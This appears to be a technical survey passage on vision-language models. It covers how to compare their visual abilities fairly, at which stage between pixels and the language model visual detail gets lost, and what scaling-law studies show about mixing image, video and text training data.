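To measure visual progress between two models, a researcher has to test both on the same items, with the same answer options and grading rules. GPT-4o's score dropped 10.7 points when MMMU-Pro went from four answer options to ten, and that drop is larger than many differences between competing models.

Both models also need the same tools, as in Epoch AI's furniture benchmark, and ideally a second test without tools. When the tools change, the older models need to be retested. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company retested all the earlier models because it had expanded the image-processing software and changed the grader since its previous reports.

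Scores also depend on the reasoning budget and the number of video frames a model receives. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on Guo and colleagues' video tasks when the limit rose from 10 frames to 500. More reasoning doesn't always help. On questions about what had happened before a scene, Astra's score fell by 14 points from one reasoning setting to the next. Some of that drop may be noise, since the categories average fewer than 50 tasks each, but it is still a good reason to report results at several settings.

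Finally, each model needs its own no-image control, with the same question and no instruction to guess. Suppose one model scores 60% without images and 80% with them, and its successor scores 70% and 85%. The successor's score with images is five points higher, but with images both models gain half of the points they could not get from text alone, so the increase is not evidence that the successor sees better.

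## What is lost between the pixels and the language model

A model that misreads an image may have lost a relevant detail at any of four stages. Software may have shrunk the image too far, the vision encoder may not have recorded the detail, the connector may have blurred it, or the language model may have received it but not used it. The stage matters for a forecast because some stages are quicker to fix than others. A developer can often raise the input resolution of an existing model, but changing what an encoder records, or how a language model uses it, takes more training. Researchers disagree about which stage loses the most, partly because some of their methods can't distinguish between the stages.

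### Small print

Suppose a phone photograph 4,032 pixels tall shows an A4 page from top to bottom. The page is 297 millimetres tall, so a letter 1.5 millimetres tall in the small print covers about 20.4 pixels. Resizing the photograph shrinks the letter in proportion:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{new image height}}{\text{old image height}}$$

The letter is 4.5 pixels tall at Gemma 3's input size of 896 pixels, 2.3 pixels tall in a single 448-pixel view, as in InternVL3.5, and 1.7 pixels tall at LLaVA-1.5's 336 pixels. A lower-case "e" has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so showing it clearly takes about five rows of pixels. With fewer rows, "e", "c" and "o" start to look alike, and once two letters produce the same pixels, no later stage can tell them apart by shape. The model may still be able to infer a letter in a word like "conditions" from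 the rest of the word, but it can't infer a digit in an account number this way.

In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, raising the input from 512 to 1,024 pixels per side added 11.34 points on perceptual tasks and 8.44 on tasks that combine several visual rules. More pixels don't always help. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on optical illusions with hidden content that people can find by viewing the picture as if from further away. Models missed the content at full size, where their attention went mostly to background detail, and found it after the researchers shrank the image. The larger image contained everything in the smaller one, so lost pixels can't explain this failure.

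### What the encoder keeps

Contrastive training does little to make an encoder record what captions leave out, such as which way a dog faces, exactly where an object is, or how many boats there are in "some boats". Early tests found weaknesses of this kind. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested models on seven very simple tasks, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, did poorly on them. Later models do much better. *VIVAS* (Kan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on this test of 74.0% for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 88.9% for a 2026 model half that size.

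Some of that improvement may be specific to the test. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* introduced new simple tasks, including tracing a continuous curve and following clues from one part of an image to another. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed them, even though some of these 2025 models had done well on earlier tests of basic vision.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the encoder was at fault. To check the encoder separately, *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of grids of coloured squares. The model has to write out the number assigned to each square's colour, which requires no outside knowledge. For two families of open models, the researchers also trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the grid from the encoder's vectors alone. If the probe succeeds on new grids, the vectors must contain the information needed to reconstruct them.

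With three colours, random guessing gets about 33% of squares right. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 35.0% on a 12-by-12 grid. The probe on its encoder got 100% on a 32-by-32 grid, which has seven times as many squares, so the encoder's output contained far more information about the grid than the model's answers did.

This comparison favours the probe in two ways. The researchers trained the probe on grids, whereas the model had no special training on them. The model also had to write a long list of numbers in order. Its accuracy generally fell towards the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that it was losing track of its position in the grid as it wrote. Asking about one square at a time would help show whether the errors came from seeing the grid poorly or from copying it out poorly.

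The probes also revealed weak points in the encoders. From the original version of Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder, a probe could recover only 75.4% of a 32-by-32 grid. After the encoder was trained as part of the full model, the probe recovered 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on charts and tables may have helped. On a 48-by-48 grid, the probe still recovered only 72.3% after the full-model training, and some of the inaccurate areas stayed in the same places across grid sizes.

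The probes also recovered squares well inside a patch more reliably than squares split between patches. Moving a dense table by a few pixels might therefore change which entries a model misreads. *Seeing Without Understanding* found a related pattern in board games, where models tended to misplace neighbouring pieces in the same direction, as if a whole region of the board had moved.

### Merging patches

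The connector usually compresses the encoder's output, but merging patches doesn't have to lose information. In the largest Qwen2.5-VL, a visual token holds more numbers than the four patch vectors it replaces combined, so it has room for everything in them. How much detail it actually keeps depends on what the connector learned to preserve.

Averaging is riskier. Gemma 3 averages the vectors of 16 patches into each visual token. Swapping two of these vectors doesn't change the average, so the token can preserve which patch was where only if the encoder has already included positions in the vectors.

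The *Grid2Matrix* probe can't measure this loss, because it uses the vectors before they reach the connector. The gap between the probe's results and the model's answers could come from the connector, the language model or both. To separate these causes, researchers have to look at the visual tokens after the connector.

### Information the language model doesn't use

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own visual encoders on six visual tasks. One task was to match a marked point on an object to the corresponding point in a second picture. The VLMs often scored no better than chance, although their encoders represented the images well enough to solve the tasks. When Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations at every layer of the VLM, accuracy stayed close to the encoder's own, so neither the connector nor the language model had destroyed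 the information on these tasks. Tuning the prompt helped a little. They concluded that the bottleneck was the language model's ability to interpret the visual representations it received.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that a VLM tends to turn what it sees into words and then compare the words. This works for a bicycle's pedal, but not for the place where two tubes of the frame meet, which has no common name. They tested this by dividing matching questions into 11,362 about points with names and 11,792 about points without. They also ran a cleaner test with common shapes, such as stars and circles, and randomly generated squiggles.

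The probe requires no training. It compares the visual tokens covering a small region around the reference point with those around each of the four options, and picks the option whose tokens are most similar. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Task | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
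| Points without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

Reasoning in words made the model much worse at matching squiggles, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions of them. The smallest Qwen3-VL did even worse, answering 29.0% correctly, compared with 74.2% for the probe.

The probe also has some unfair advantages here. The researchers give it the regions to compare, while the model has to find the labels in the picture, and they report the result from the probe's best layer. But the model also has to find the labels when the shapes are common, and it is almost perfect on those, so finding the labels can't explain most of its trouble with squiggles.

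Shahgir and colleagues also used the logit lens, which takes a vector from inside the language model and finds the word that the model would produce from it. For a star, the decoded words changed across the layers from unrelated ones to "pointed" and then "star". The vectors for squiggles never became as distinct. Teaching models made-up names for the new shapes improved performance. Training directly on the matching task improved it more, and the models then relied less on names. The same architecture can evidently compare shapes visually, so the failure seems to come from its training.

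The words-first explanation also fits the finding in Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues' *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* that models recalled about half as many facts about something when they saw it as when they read its name.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested use directly by blocking attention from selected words to the visual tokens and measuring the loss of accuracy. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered counting questions immediately, blocking this attention while it wrote the answer made no observable difference, but blocking it earlier, while the model processed the question, lowered accuracy. When the model reasoned in words first, it still needed the image while writing. On synthetic questions, blocking attention to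 the image after the first 32 tokens of the answer caused about two thirds of the loss from blocking it at the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss.

A drop in accuracy in this test is good evidence that the blocked route mattered. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the information may already have passed into the question's vectors.

The language model may also identify the right evidence and then give the answer that its text suggests. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture in which women are playing soccer and men are playing volleyball. A model has to complete "Some women are playing ___ on the beach" and may write "volleyball". In such cases, four open models confirmed that soccer was present 64–93% of the time but correctly denied that the women were playing volleyball only 16–30%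 of the time. The correct answer was always yes to the first kind of question and always no to the second, so a habit of saying yes could account for some of this difference.

If models have the evidence but underuse it, highlighting it should improve their accuracy. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking the image to highlight regions the model's own deep layers had picked out improved accuracy in four open model families, without any training.

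### How many failures are perception errors?

Other researchers attribute most failures to perception. The first version of *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, attributed about 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and only 1% to reasoning alone. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), people inspected the models' written reasoning on another kind of abstract puzzle and traced about 80% of failures to perception.

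These figures conflict less than they seem to with the claim that the language model is the bottleneck. A description of a puzzle can be wrong because the encoder missed a shape or because the language model failed to use what the encoder recorded. A study of written output counts both as perception errors. It can separate misreading a puzzle from misapplying its rule, but it can't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the misreading.

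*VRIQ*'s October 2026 revision no longer gives the 56/43/1 split. It cautions that a model may not rely on its description of an image to reach its answer, because a reasoning model may have worked on the problem before writing the description. The revision instead uses 209 puzzles, each with a correct description that people have checked. Each model describes the puzzle and then solves it, and GPT-5.2 judges the description.

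The paper's main results don't include how many puzzles each model solved despite describing them incorrectly, but this can be calculated from the published percentages. Claude Opus 5 described about 179 puzzles acceptably and solved 163 of those. It solved about 190 puzzles overall, so it must have solved 27 of the 30 that it described incorrectly. The last column gives the result of this subtraction for each model, assuming that all the figures come from the same runs.

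| Model | Acceptable descriptions | Solved after an acceptable description | Solved after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% |

When the three older models described a puzzle incorrectly, they solved it little more often than they would have by guessing. For the two 2026 models, a faulty description made no difference to whether they solved the puzzle. Their descriptions are therefore poor evidence of what they saw, and splitting their results by description would be meaningless. The last column covers only 16 puzzles for GPT-4o and about 30 for each of the newer models, but the contrast is far too large to be noise.

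These 209 puzzles are also easier than the full benchmark. GPT-4o solved 84.7% of them, but averaged 30.3% on *VRIQ*'s abstract puzzles and 54.3% on those with natural images. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70.9% on the abstract puzzles, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.0%, and people averaged 90.3%. The cause of the newer models' failures on the harder items is still unclear.

Giving a model a correct description of the image is a better test than judging the description it writes itself. *Lost in Perception* (2026) uses this test for physics and geometry, and defines the loss from perception as accuracy with a true caption minus accuracy with the image. In *VRIQ*, true descriptions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on sequence puzzles by 28.4 points, but GPT-4o's scores by only 2.0 to 5.9 points, depending on the type of puzzle. The gain still reflects losses at several stages, because a description also puts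 the information into text, the form language models handle best.

Counts of perception errors can exaggerate how much better perception would help. In one comparison in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separating perception from reasoning cut errors in reading the example images from 38 to 22. But errors in working out the rule rose from four to nine, and total failures fell only from 44 to 37. In some puzzles, the perception error had hidden a difficulty in working out the rule. Counting only failures can also miss some misreadings. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) found perception errors behind 29% of a leading model's correct answers.

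The evidence suggests that on matching tasks, the encoders and connectors of open models preserve much more visual information than the models' answers show, and that the main loss is in how the language model uses it. On dense grids, the loss occurs after the encoder, though the connector may contribute to it. Tiny print can be lost before the image reaches the encoder.

#### Open and closed models

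Most of this evidence may not apply to the leading closed models. Probing and blocking attention require access to a model's internal vectors. Outsiders have that access only for open models and can study closed models only through their answers. Most of the open models tested here have fewer than 40 billion parameters.

The answers of closed models show some similar failures, but at very different levels of difficulty. GPT-5-mini transcribed 97.3% of 6-by-6 grids perfectly and none of the 9-by-9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash transcribed 97.3% of 9-by-9 grids perfectly and failed completely only at 20 by 20.

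Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always named a single colour. When told to list the candidates first, GPT-5.4-mini still gave a single answer 54.7% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemini. A procedure that made GPT-5.4-mini inspect the image, judge whether the question was ambiguous and then decide reduced its rate to 9.2%. The models had evidently detected the other cars, and answering about the most prominent one may be a conversational habit, so this is only modest evidence of a problem with vision.

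### Attempts to reduce the loss

Using a larger encoder has had mixed results. In the InternVL3.5 family, moving from a 300-million-parameter encoder to a six-billion-parameter one raised the *Grid2Matrix* probe's accuracy on 64-by-64 grids from 69.3% to 73.3%. But the full model with the larger encoder was less accurate on 12-by-12 grids, at 39.6% compared with 46.2%, even though its language model was also larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language model couldn't make good use of the richer vectors. In Qwen3-VL, the smaller of two encoders preserved the grids better, but the versions with larger language models gave better answers.

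Kan and colleagues, a team largely from Tencent, found that two encoders did no better than one. They combined SigLIP2, which was trained on captioned images, with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone and records shapes and edges more precisely. Accuracy at finding a described object fell from 62.1% to 60.9%, while the reading score rose from 60.2 to 60.5. They ran the comparison early in training, after 500 billion tokens, so longer training or another way of combining the encoders could still help.

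Their own remedy, VIVAS, changes what the model has to predict. Ordinary pre-training measures errors only on the text, so a model can ignore any visual detail that doesn't help it predict the next word. Kan and colleagues built a vocabulary of 150,000 visual codes from SigLIP2 and DINOv3 features, each standing for a kind of image patch. During pre-training, the model has to predict these codes as well as the words:

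$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{text}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{vision}}$$

The image still enters through the usual encoder. The team trained one four-billion-parameter model with the visual term and one without it, so comparing the two helps show the term's effect.

| Benchmark | Text prediction only | With visual prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench-2D (position and number of objects) | 74.2 | 80.4 | 6.2 |
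| RefCOCO (finding a described object) | 88.1 | 93.6 | 5.5 |
| CVBench-3D (depth and distance) | 87.7 | 93.0 | 5.3 |
| Simple tasks from *Vision language models are blind* | 85.4 | 88.9 | 3.5 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 36.4 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| MMBench, English (general questions) | 83.2 | 83.9 | 0.7 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 94.1 | 94.4 | 0.3 |

The largest gains are in position, number and depth, the details that captions tend to leave out. This supports the idea that text-only training targets cause part of the loss. However, all parts of the model were trained together, so the result doesn't show which stage improved.

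Visual prediction explains only part of VIVAS's good scores. On the simple tasks, the version without it still scored 13.5 points higher than Qwen3-VL-4B, so other differences in data or training mattered more there than visual prediction did. The choice of visual codes also matters, since codes that the team derived from pixels alone slightly lowered scores in the early-stage tests.

The gain also depended on when visual prediction was added. On VisuLogic, a visual reasoning benchmark, adding it during pre-training raised the score from 23.1 to 25.7, while adding it only in the later training stages raised the score to 23.3. If this holds for larger models, developers would need new pre-training runs to get the method's benefits. Narrower repairs can come sooner, as *VLMs Need Words* showed by training existing models to match shapes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct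 answers, is another option after pre-training.

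## Training data and scaling laws for images and text together

The VIVAS experiments suggest that what a VLM learns from a picture usually depends heavily on the accompanying text. The internet has a vast number of pictures, but far fewer with text that describes them closely.

### What captions leave out

People usually write captions for readers who can already see the picture. Someone who posts a photograph of a dog on a beach might write "Max's first swim" without mentioning that the dog is to the left of a red bucket or that there are three boats behind it. Researchers call this omission of obvious details "reporting bias". It particularly affects counts, positions and relations between objects, which a reader can see at a glance.

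*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much visual learning depends on the text. The experiment used models with no vision encoder, so the models had to learn visual processing from raw image patches. The loss covered only the text, so the processing of visual tokens could improve only as far as those tokens helped predict the text. Early in training the visual tokens carried little useful information and the model largely ignored them, so the loss on image data fell slowly before dropping sharply. In one middle layer of a model, the share of attention going to visual tokens rose from 0.217 before the drop to 0.645 after it. Chen and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but it suggests why captions that rarely depend on the picture may slow visual learning.

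One remedy is to have an existing VLM write a new, fuller caption for each image. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026) compared captions from the web with synthetic ones. The synthetic captions improved the model's answers to questions about images but made it worse at predicting ordinary text. Their cosine distance from ordinary web text, a measure of dissimilarity, was 0.286, compared with 0.196 for the web captions. A developer who switches to synthetic captions may therefore need to protect the model's language ability in some other way.

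Synthetic captions are also limited by the model that writes them. If the captioning model miscounts the boats in an image, a model trained on the new caption learns the wrong number. If the captioning model leaves the boats out, the new caption is no better than the original in that respect.

More training on the same captions brings diminishing gains. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) describes GenLIP, an image model trained on a collection of recaptioned images, Recap-DataComp-1B. Its scores rose steeply as training grew from one billion to four billion samples, but going from four to eight billion brought only minor gains on visual questions and captioning. If the collection has roughly a billion images, as its name suggests, the longer runs used each image several times. The gains may have flattened because of this repetition or because the model had already learned most of what it could from the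 captions. *Caption First, VQA Second* (2026) argues more generally that adding data improves multimodal models less consistently than text models, and that researchers have paid too little attention to the range of meaning the data covers.

### A formula for the value of more data

Researchers estimate what more data is worth by training many small models and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The usual form is

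$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss on data held back from training, N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. A and B set the size of the two avoidable parts of the loss, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly those parts shrink as the model and the data grow.

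*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, by researchers at Apple and Sorbonne University, is based on 457 trained models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. For early fusion, the fitted exponents were 0.301 for parameters (α) and 0.335 for data (β). Doubling the parameters therefore reduces the loss term that depends on model size by about 19%, and doubling the data reduces the term that depends on data by about 21%.

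Training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. The best choice follows two further power laws:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{b}$$

Here C is the compute, and a and b add up to about 1. For the early-fusion models, a was 0.526 and b was 0.473. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 3.4 times larger and train on 3.0 times as many tokens. For text-only models, the best split of compute between model size and training tokens is similarly even.

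The formula predicted the loss of eight-billion-parameter models, larger than any used to fit it, with an average error of 0.55%. The exponents are less certain. When the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of their runs, α had a standard deviation of 0.10 and β one of 0.03, because they had tried fewer model sizes than data sizes. The data mix also affected a, which was 0.527 when captions made up 45% of the mix and 0.582 when they made up 20%, with more plain text instead, so mixes rich in images favoured longer training over larger models.

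### Competition and synergy

The basic formula counts all tokens together, whether they come from a photograph or a novel. Aghajanyan and colleagues changed this in 2023 with a law covering text, images and speech. As *NaViL* (2025) summarises it, they represented synergy and competition between kinds of data as an added term. In outline,

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = L_{\text{separate}} + I$$

where L_separate is the loss expected from the contributions of each kind of data considered separately, and I is the effect of combining them. A negative I means synergy, since the mixture does better than expected. A positive I means that the kinds of data compete.

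*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) estimates how one type of data affects learning from another separately in each direction, because a single interaction term can't capture cases where text helps a model learn about images but images make it worse at text. The estimates come from 268 experiments on text, images and audio, using mixture-of-experts (MoE) models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. An MoE model sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, so only some of its parameters are active at a time.

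Instead of adding a term to the loss, Khandelwal and colleagues adjusted the amount of data that counts. For text trained together with images, and with nothing repeated, the effective amount is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{text}} \, e^{v h}$$

where h is the share of image tokens in the mix and v is the fitted effect of images on text. They estimated v at −0.558. In a mix of one trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, h is 0.091, so the text is worth about 950 billion tokens. The images cost the model the equivalent of about 50 billion tokens of text. Another part of the law accounts for the parameters that images and text have to share. In this example, it makes the model predict text as if it were about 4% smaller.

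The estimated effect of text on images was also negative, at −0.583. But the models were learning both to describe images and to generate them, and in a separate fit the effect of text was +0.400 on describing images and −0.716 on generating them. The first figure is the relevant one for a VLM, which only has to produce text. Khandelwal and colleagues did not separate the effect of images on text in this way, so the 50-billion-token penalty might be different for a model that never generates images.

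*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, also found that text helps visual understanding. The researchers kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose in every category of visual question, with the largest relative gains on questions that needed outside knowledge or involved reading text and charts. Better language ability alone can raise those scores, as the earlier tests without images showed. Scores for basic visual abilities, such as counting and spatial understanding, rose more steadily but by less. Adding text also increased total training up to fivefold, so the experiment doesn't show that text was a better use of the compute than more images would have been.

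### Does vision need more data than language?

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, reported that vision is "significantly more data-hungry than language". They trained models from scratch to predict the next word of a text and to generate images by removing noise. At each of several compute budgets, they varied the model's size and adjusted the amount of data to keep total compute the same, looking for the split between size and data that gave the lowest loss. They then compared how the best split changed as the budget grew.

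For language, the optimal number of parameters grew with compute to the power a = 0.47, and the optimal amount of data grew with compute to the power b = 0.53. For vision, a was 0.37 and b was 0.63, so more of any extra compute should go to data. The ratio of vision data to language data needed would be 14 times higher for a model with 100 billion parameters than for one with one billion, and 51 times higher at one trillion. A developer would have to either give the model too little visual data or use a great deal of compute on more text than it needs.

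MoE models had a smaller gap, with a b of 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. With these exponents, the same calculation gives an increase of about 10 times, instead of 51, over the same thousandfold range of active parameters. Both figures are long extrapolations. Tong and colleagues' comparisons reach about 10²¹ operations, while Chen and colleagues put the training of Kimi K2.5, a recent large model, at around 10²⁵.

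Other studies don't find the same asymmetry. The table gives each study's b, the exponent for data. For Chen and colleagues, b is calculated from their a.

| Study | What the model predicts from visual data | b for text | b for vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | Images | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, MoE | Images | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, MoE | Images and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
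| *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, early fusion | Captions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Chen and colleagues, MoE with encoder | Text about images | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Chen and colleagues, MoE without encoder | Text about images | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Only Tong and colleagues, who measured how well a model generates images, found that data must grow faster for vision than for language. When the model only produced text about images, the exponent for vision was about the same as for text or lower. Without an encoder, extra compute was better used on a larger model, presumably because the language model had to take over the encoder's work.

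The task can't be the whole explanation, because Khandelwal and colleagues also trained their models to generate images and found an even split. But they converted images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, counted all parameters instead of only the active ones, and included caption text in their visual loss. Any of these choices could change the exponent, so the evidence that vision needs especially large amounts of data is weak for VLMs.

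These exponents also describe how data requirements grow, not how much data a task takes to learn. Two kinds of data can have the same b even if one takes ten times as many tokens to reach a useful level of performance.

### The evidence on early and late fusion

Studies of early and late fusion often disagree because they compare different things. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* compares early-fusion models with late-fusion models trained entirely from scratch, including their separate vision encoders. It therefore tests whether a separate encoder helps when it has not been pretrained. At equal compute, the two designs reached about the same loss. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

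The paper also concludes that late fusion needs more parameters for the same compute, but the two designs differ less in how they scale than its main table suggests. The table lists a = 0.636 for late fusion and a = 0.526 for early fusion. The 0.636 looks like a misprint, because the paper's other figures for late fusion imply 0.538. After fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters, early fusion averaged 47.6% on visual questions and late fusion 46.8%, a difference too small to be strong evidence for either design.

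Another experiment compared training an early-fusion model from scratch with starting from a language model already trained on more than two trillion tokens. The early-fusion model caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text and images. Starting from scratch therefore seems to require less training overall if the language model's own training is counted, but more for a developer who already has a language model.

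#### With and without a trained encoder

Chen and colleagues compared models that had a trained SigLIP 2 encoder with models that had no encoder. The language models had up to 44 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion were active. The encoder had almost no effect on text but lowered the loss on multimodal data at every compute budget they tested. At the largest budget, models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

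That disadvantage shrank as training compute increased. Chen and colleagues extended the fitted curves and predict that models without an encoder would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 10²². Large developers already use far more compute than this, so if the prediction is right, a trained encoder is already unnecessary for them on average. Nobody has confirmed the prediction with a training run of that size, and it assumes that the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows.

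Results varied widely around this average, depending on the subject. On science and mathematics questions, which consist mostly of text, symbols and simple diagrams, the models without an encoder had nearly caught up with those that have one. Chen and colleagues expect them to catch up next on charts, and much later on screenshots, text recognition and captions of natural images. The trained encoder helps most on tasks that depend on fine visual detail, which are also the tasks where VLMs have most needed to improve.

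#### When to introduce images

In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) isolated the effect of when captions are introduced in training. All their models used a trained SigLIP 2 encoder and the same amounts of text and captions, totaling 56 billion tokens. Some models trained on both from the start, while others trained on text alone first, so captions made up a larger share of their remaining data. The results for one-billion-parameter models were as follows.

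| Text-only steps first | Captions' share afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss | MME (visual questions) | GQA (visual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| 24,000 | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

Introducing images later lowered the caption loss and raised the text loss. The last row is an extreme case because the model saw no plain text in the second stage. Its language ability collapsed, with text perplexity rising from about 21 to about 350. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose between. Developers normally keep some text in the training mix, so the middle row better represents late fusion.

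The lower caption loss did not reliably produce better answers about images. The latest schedule's advantage in caption loss over the earliest also shrank with scale, from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at one billion, while the damage to text stayed nearly the same. Under Liew and colleagues' fitted law, the advantage halves each time model size quadruples. They conclude that early fusion is the better choice, although their largest model had only 3.5 billion parameters.

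*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reaches the same conclusion and describes a cause it calls "vision laziness": a model that is shown images only late in training relies on its language prior and improves its visual processing less. The researchers tested their main findings on MoE models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens. That is larger than in most studies of this kind but small by commercial standards.

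These studies favour showing the model images early in training. The trained encoder still helped at every scale anyone measured, so the evidence doesn't yet support discarding it. A developer can keep the encoder and still introduce images early, as Liew and colleagues did in their early-fusion runs.

### Can images and video extend the supply of data?

Developers have a practical reason to hope that models can learn from images and video what they would otherwise learn from text. Tong and colleagues argue that high-quality text is finite and nearly exhausted, while the visual world offers an almost endless supply of new material. How much this helps depends on whether visual data can substitute for the missing text, which is hard to judge from the number of visual tokens.

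The number of visual tokens in a dataset depends on how its images are encoded, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more data. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* uses three caption collections with about three billion images in total. At 256 visual tokens each, these come to roughly 770 billion visual tokens, compared with 6.6 trillion tokens in the paper's text collection. If a developer instead encoded each image with 1,296 tokens, as Qwen2.5-VL does for a 1,008-by-1,008-pixel image, the same collections would contain 3.9 trillion visual tokens, about five times as many.

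Repeating images doesn't extend the supply much either. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over the same visual data is worth 63% of a pass over new data, a third pass 23% and a fifth only 3%. Training five times on five billion visual tokens is therefore worth about the same as training once on 10 billion new ones. Earlier work on text found little harm in up to four repetitions. Some of the difference may come from the MoE design, which can overfit repeated data faster than ordinary models. Repetition can still be worthwhile. In a planning example with one trillion unique visual tokens and 15 trillion text tokens, the best plan under the same scaling law was to go through the visual data 2.6 times and leave about a third of the text unused, because the example gave equal weight to text, vision and audio.

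#### Effects on text ability

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model trained with added video predicted held-out web text slightly better than the text-only model, while the one trained with added image-caption pairs predicted it worst. On a separate collection of notes, which differed more from the training text, every mixed model did worse than the text-only one. Tong and colleagues blame the style of the captions for the weaker language performance, because raw video has no captions and did the least harm.

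This is encouraging for developers who want one model to handle both kinds of data, but it is a weak test of whether video can replace text because the mixed models had about twice as much training in total. A stronger test would compare 520 billion tokens of text plus video with a larger amount of text alone to measure how many text tokens the video could replace.

Tong and colleagues also compared multimodal and text-only models at a budget of 10²¹ operations. Among ordinary models, the multimodal one did slightly better on web text, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.6. Among MoE models, the multimodal one did slightly worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0. These small differences suggest that visual data has little effect on text ability.

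Other experiments found small drops in language performance. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding image-understanding data to a fixed 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered language scores, and adding image-generation data made little difference. Liew and colleagues estimated that, for predicting text, a token from captioned images was worth 0.44 of a text token and a token from web documents that mix text and images was worth 0.77, before a further penalty for the change in data type. Much of the mixed documents' higher value probably comes from the ordinary paragraphs they contain.

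Text was a much worse substitute for captioned images than the reverse. For predicting captions, a text token was worth only 0.013 of a caption token, so 100 billion tokens of text would replace just 1.3 billion tokens of captioned images. The results on visual questions suggest that more text may help a model use visual information, but it can't make up for a shortage of good image-text pairs.

Visual data helps with visual tasks even without labels. In another of Tong and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion tokens of general data (text, captioned images or plain video) beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions. Large archives of uncaptioned video might therefore improve VLMs.

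These experiments may underestimate the value of video. Tong and colleagues sampled one frame per second, shrank each frame to 224 pixels per side, and processed it with an encoder designed for single images. Much of the movement in a video, such as a hand turning a screw, would be lost between frames. Sampling more frames at higher resolution would preserve it but greatly increase the number of visual tokens.

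## The hardware cost of training on mixed images and text

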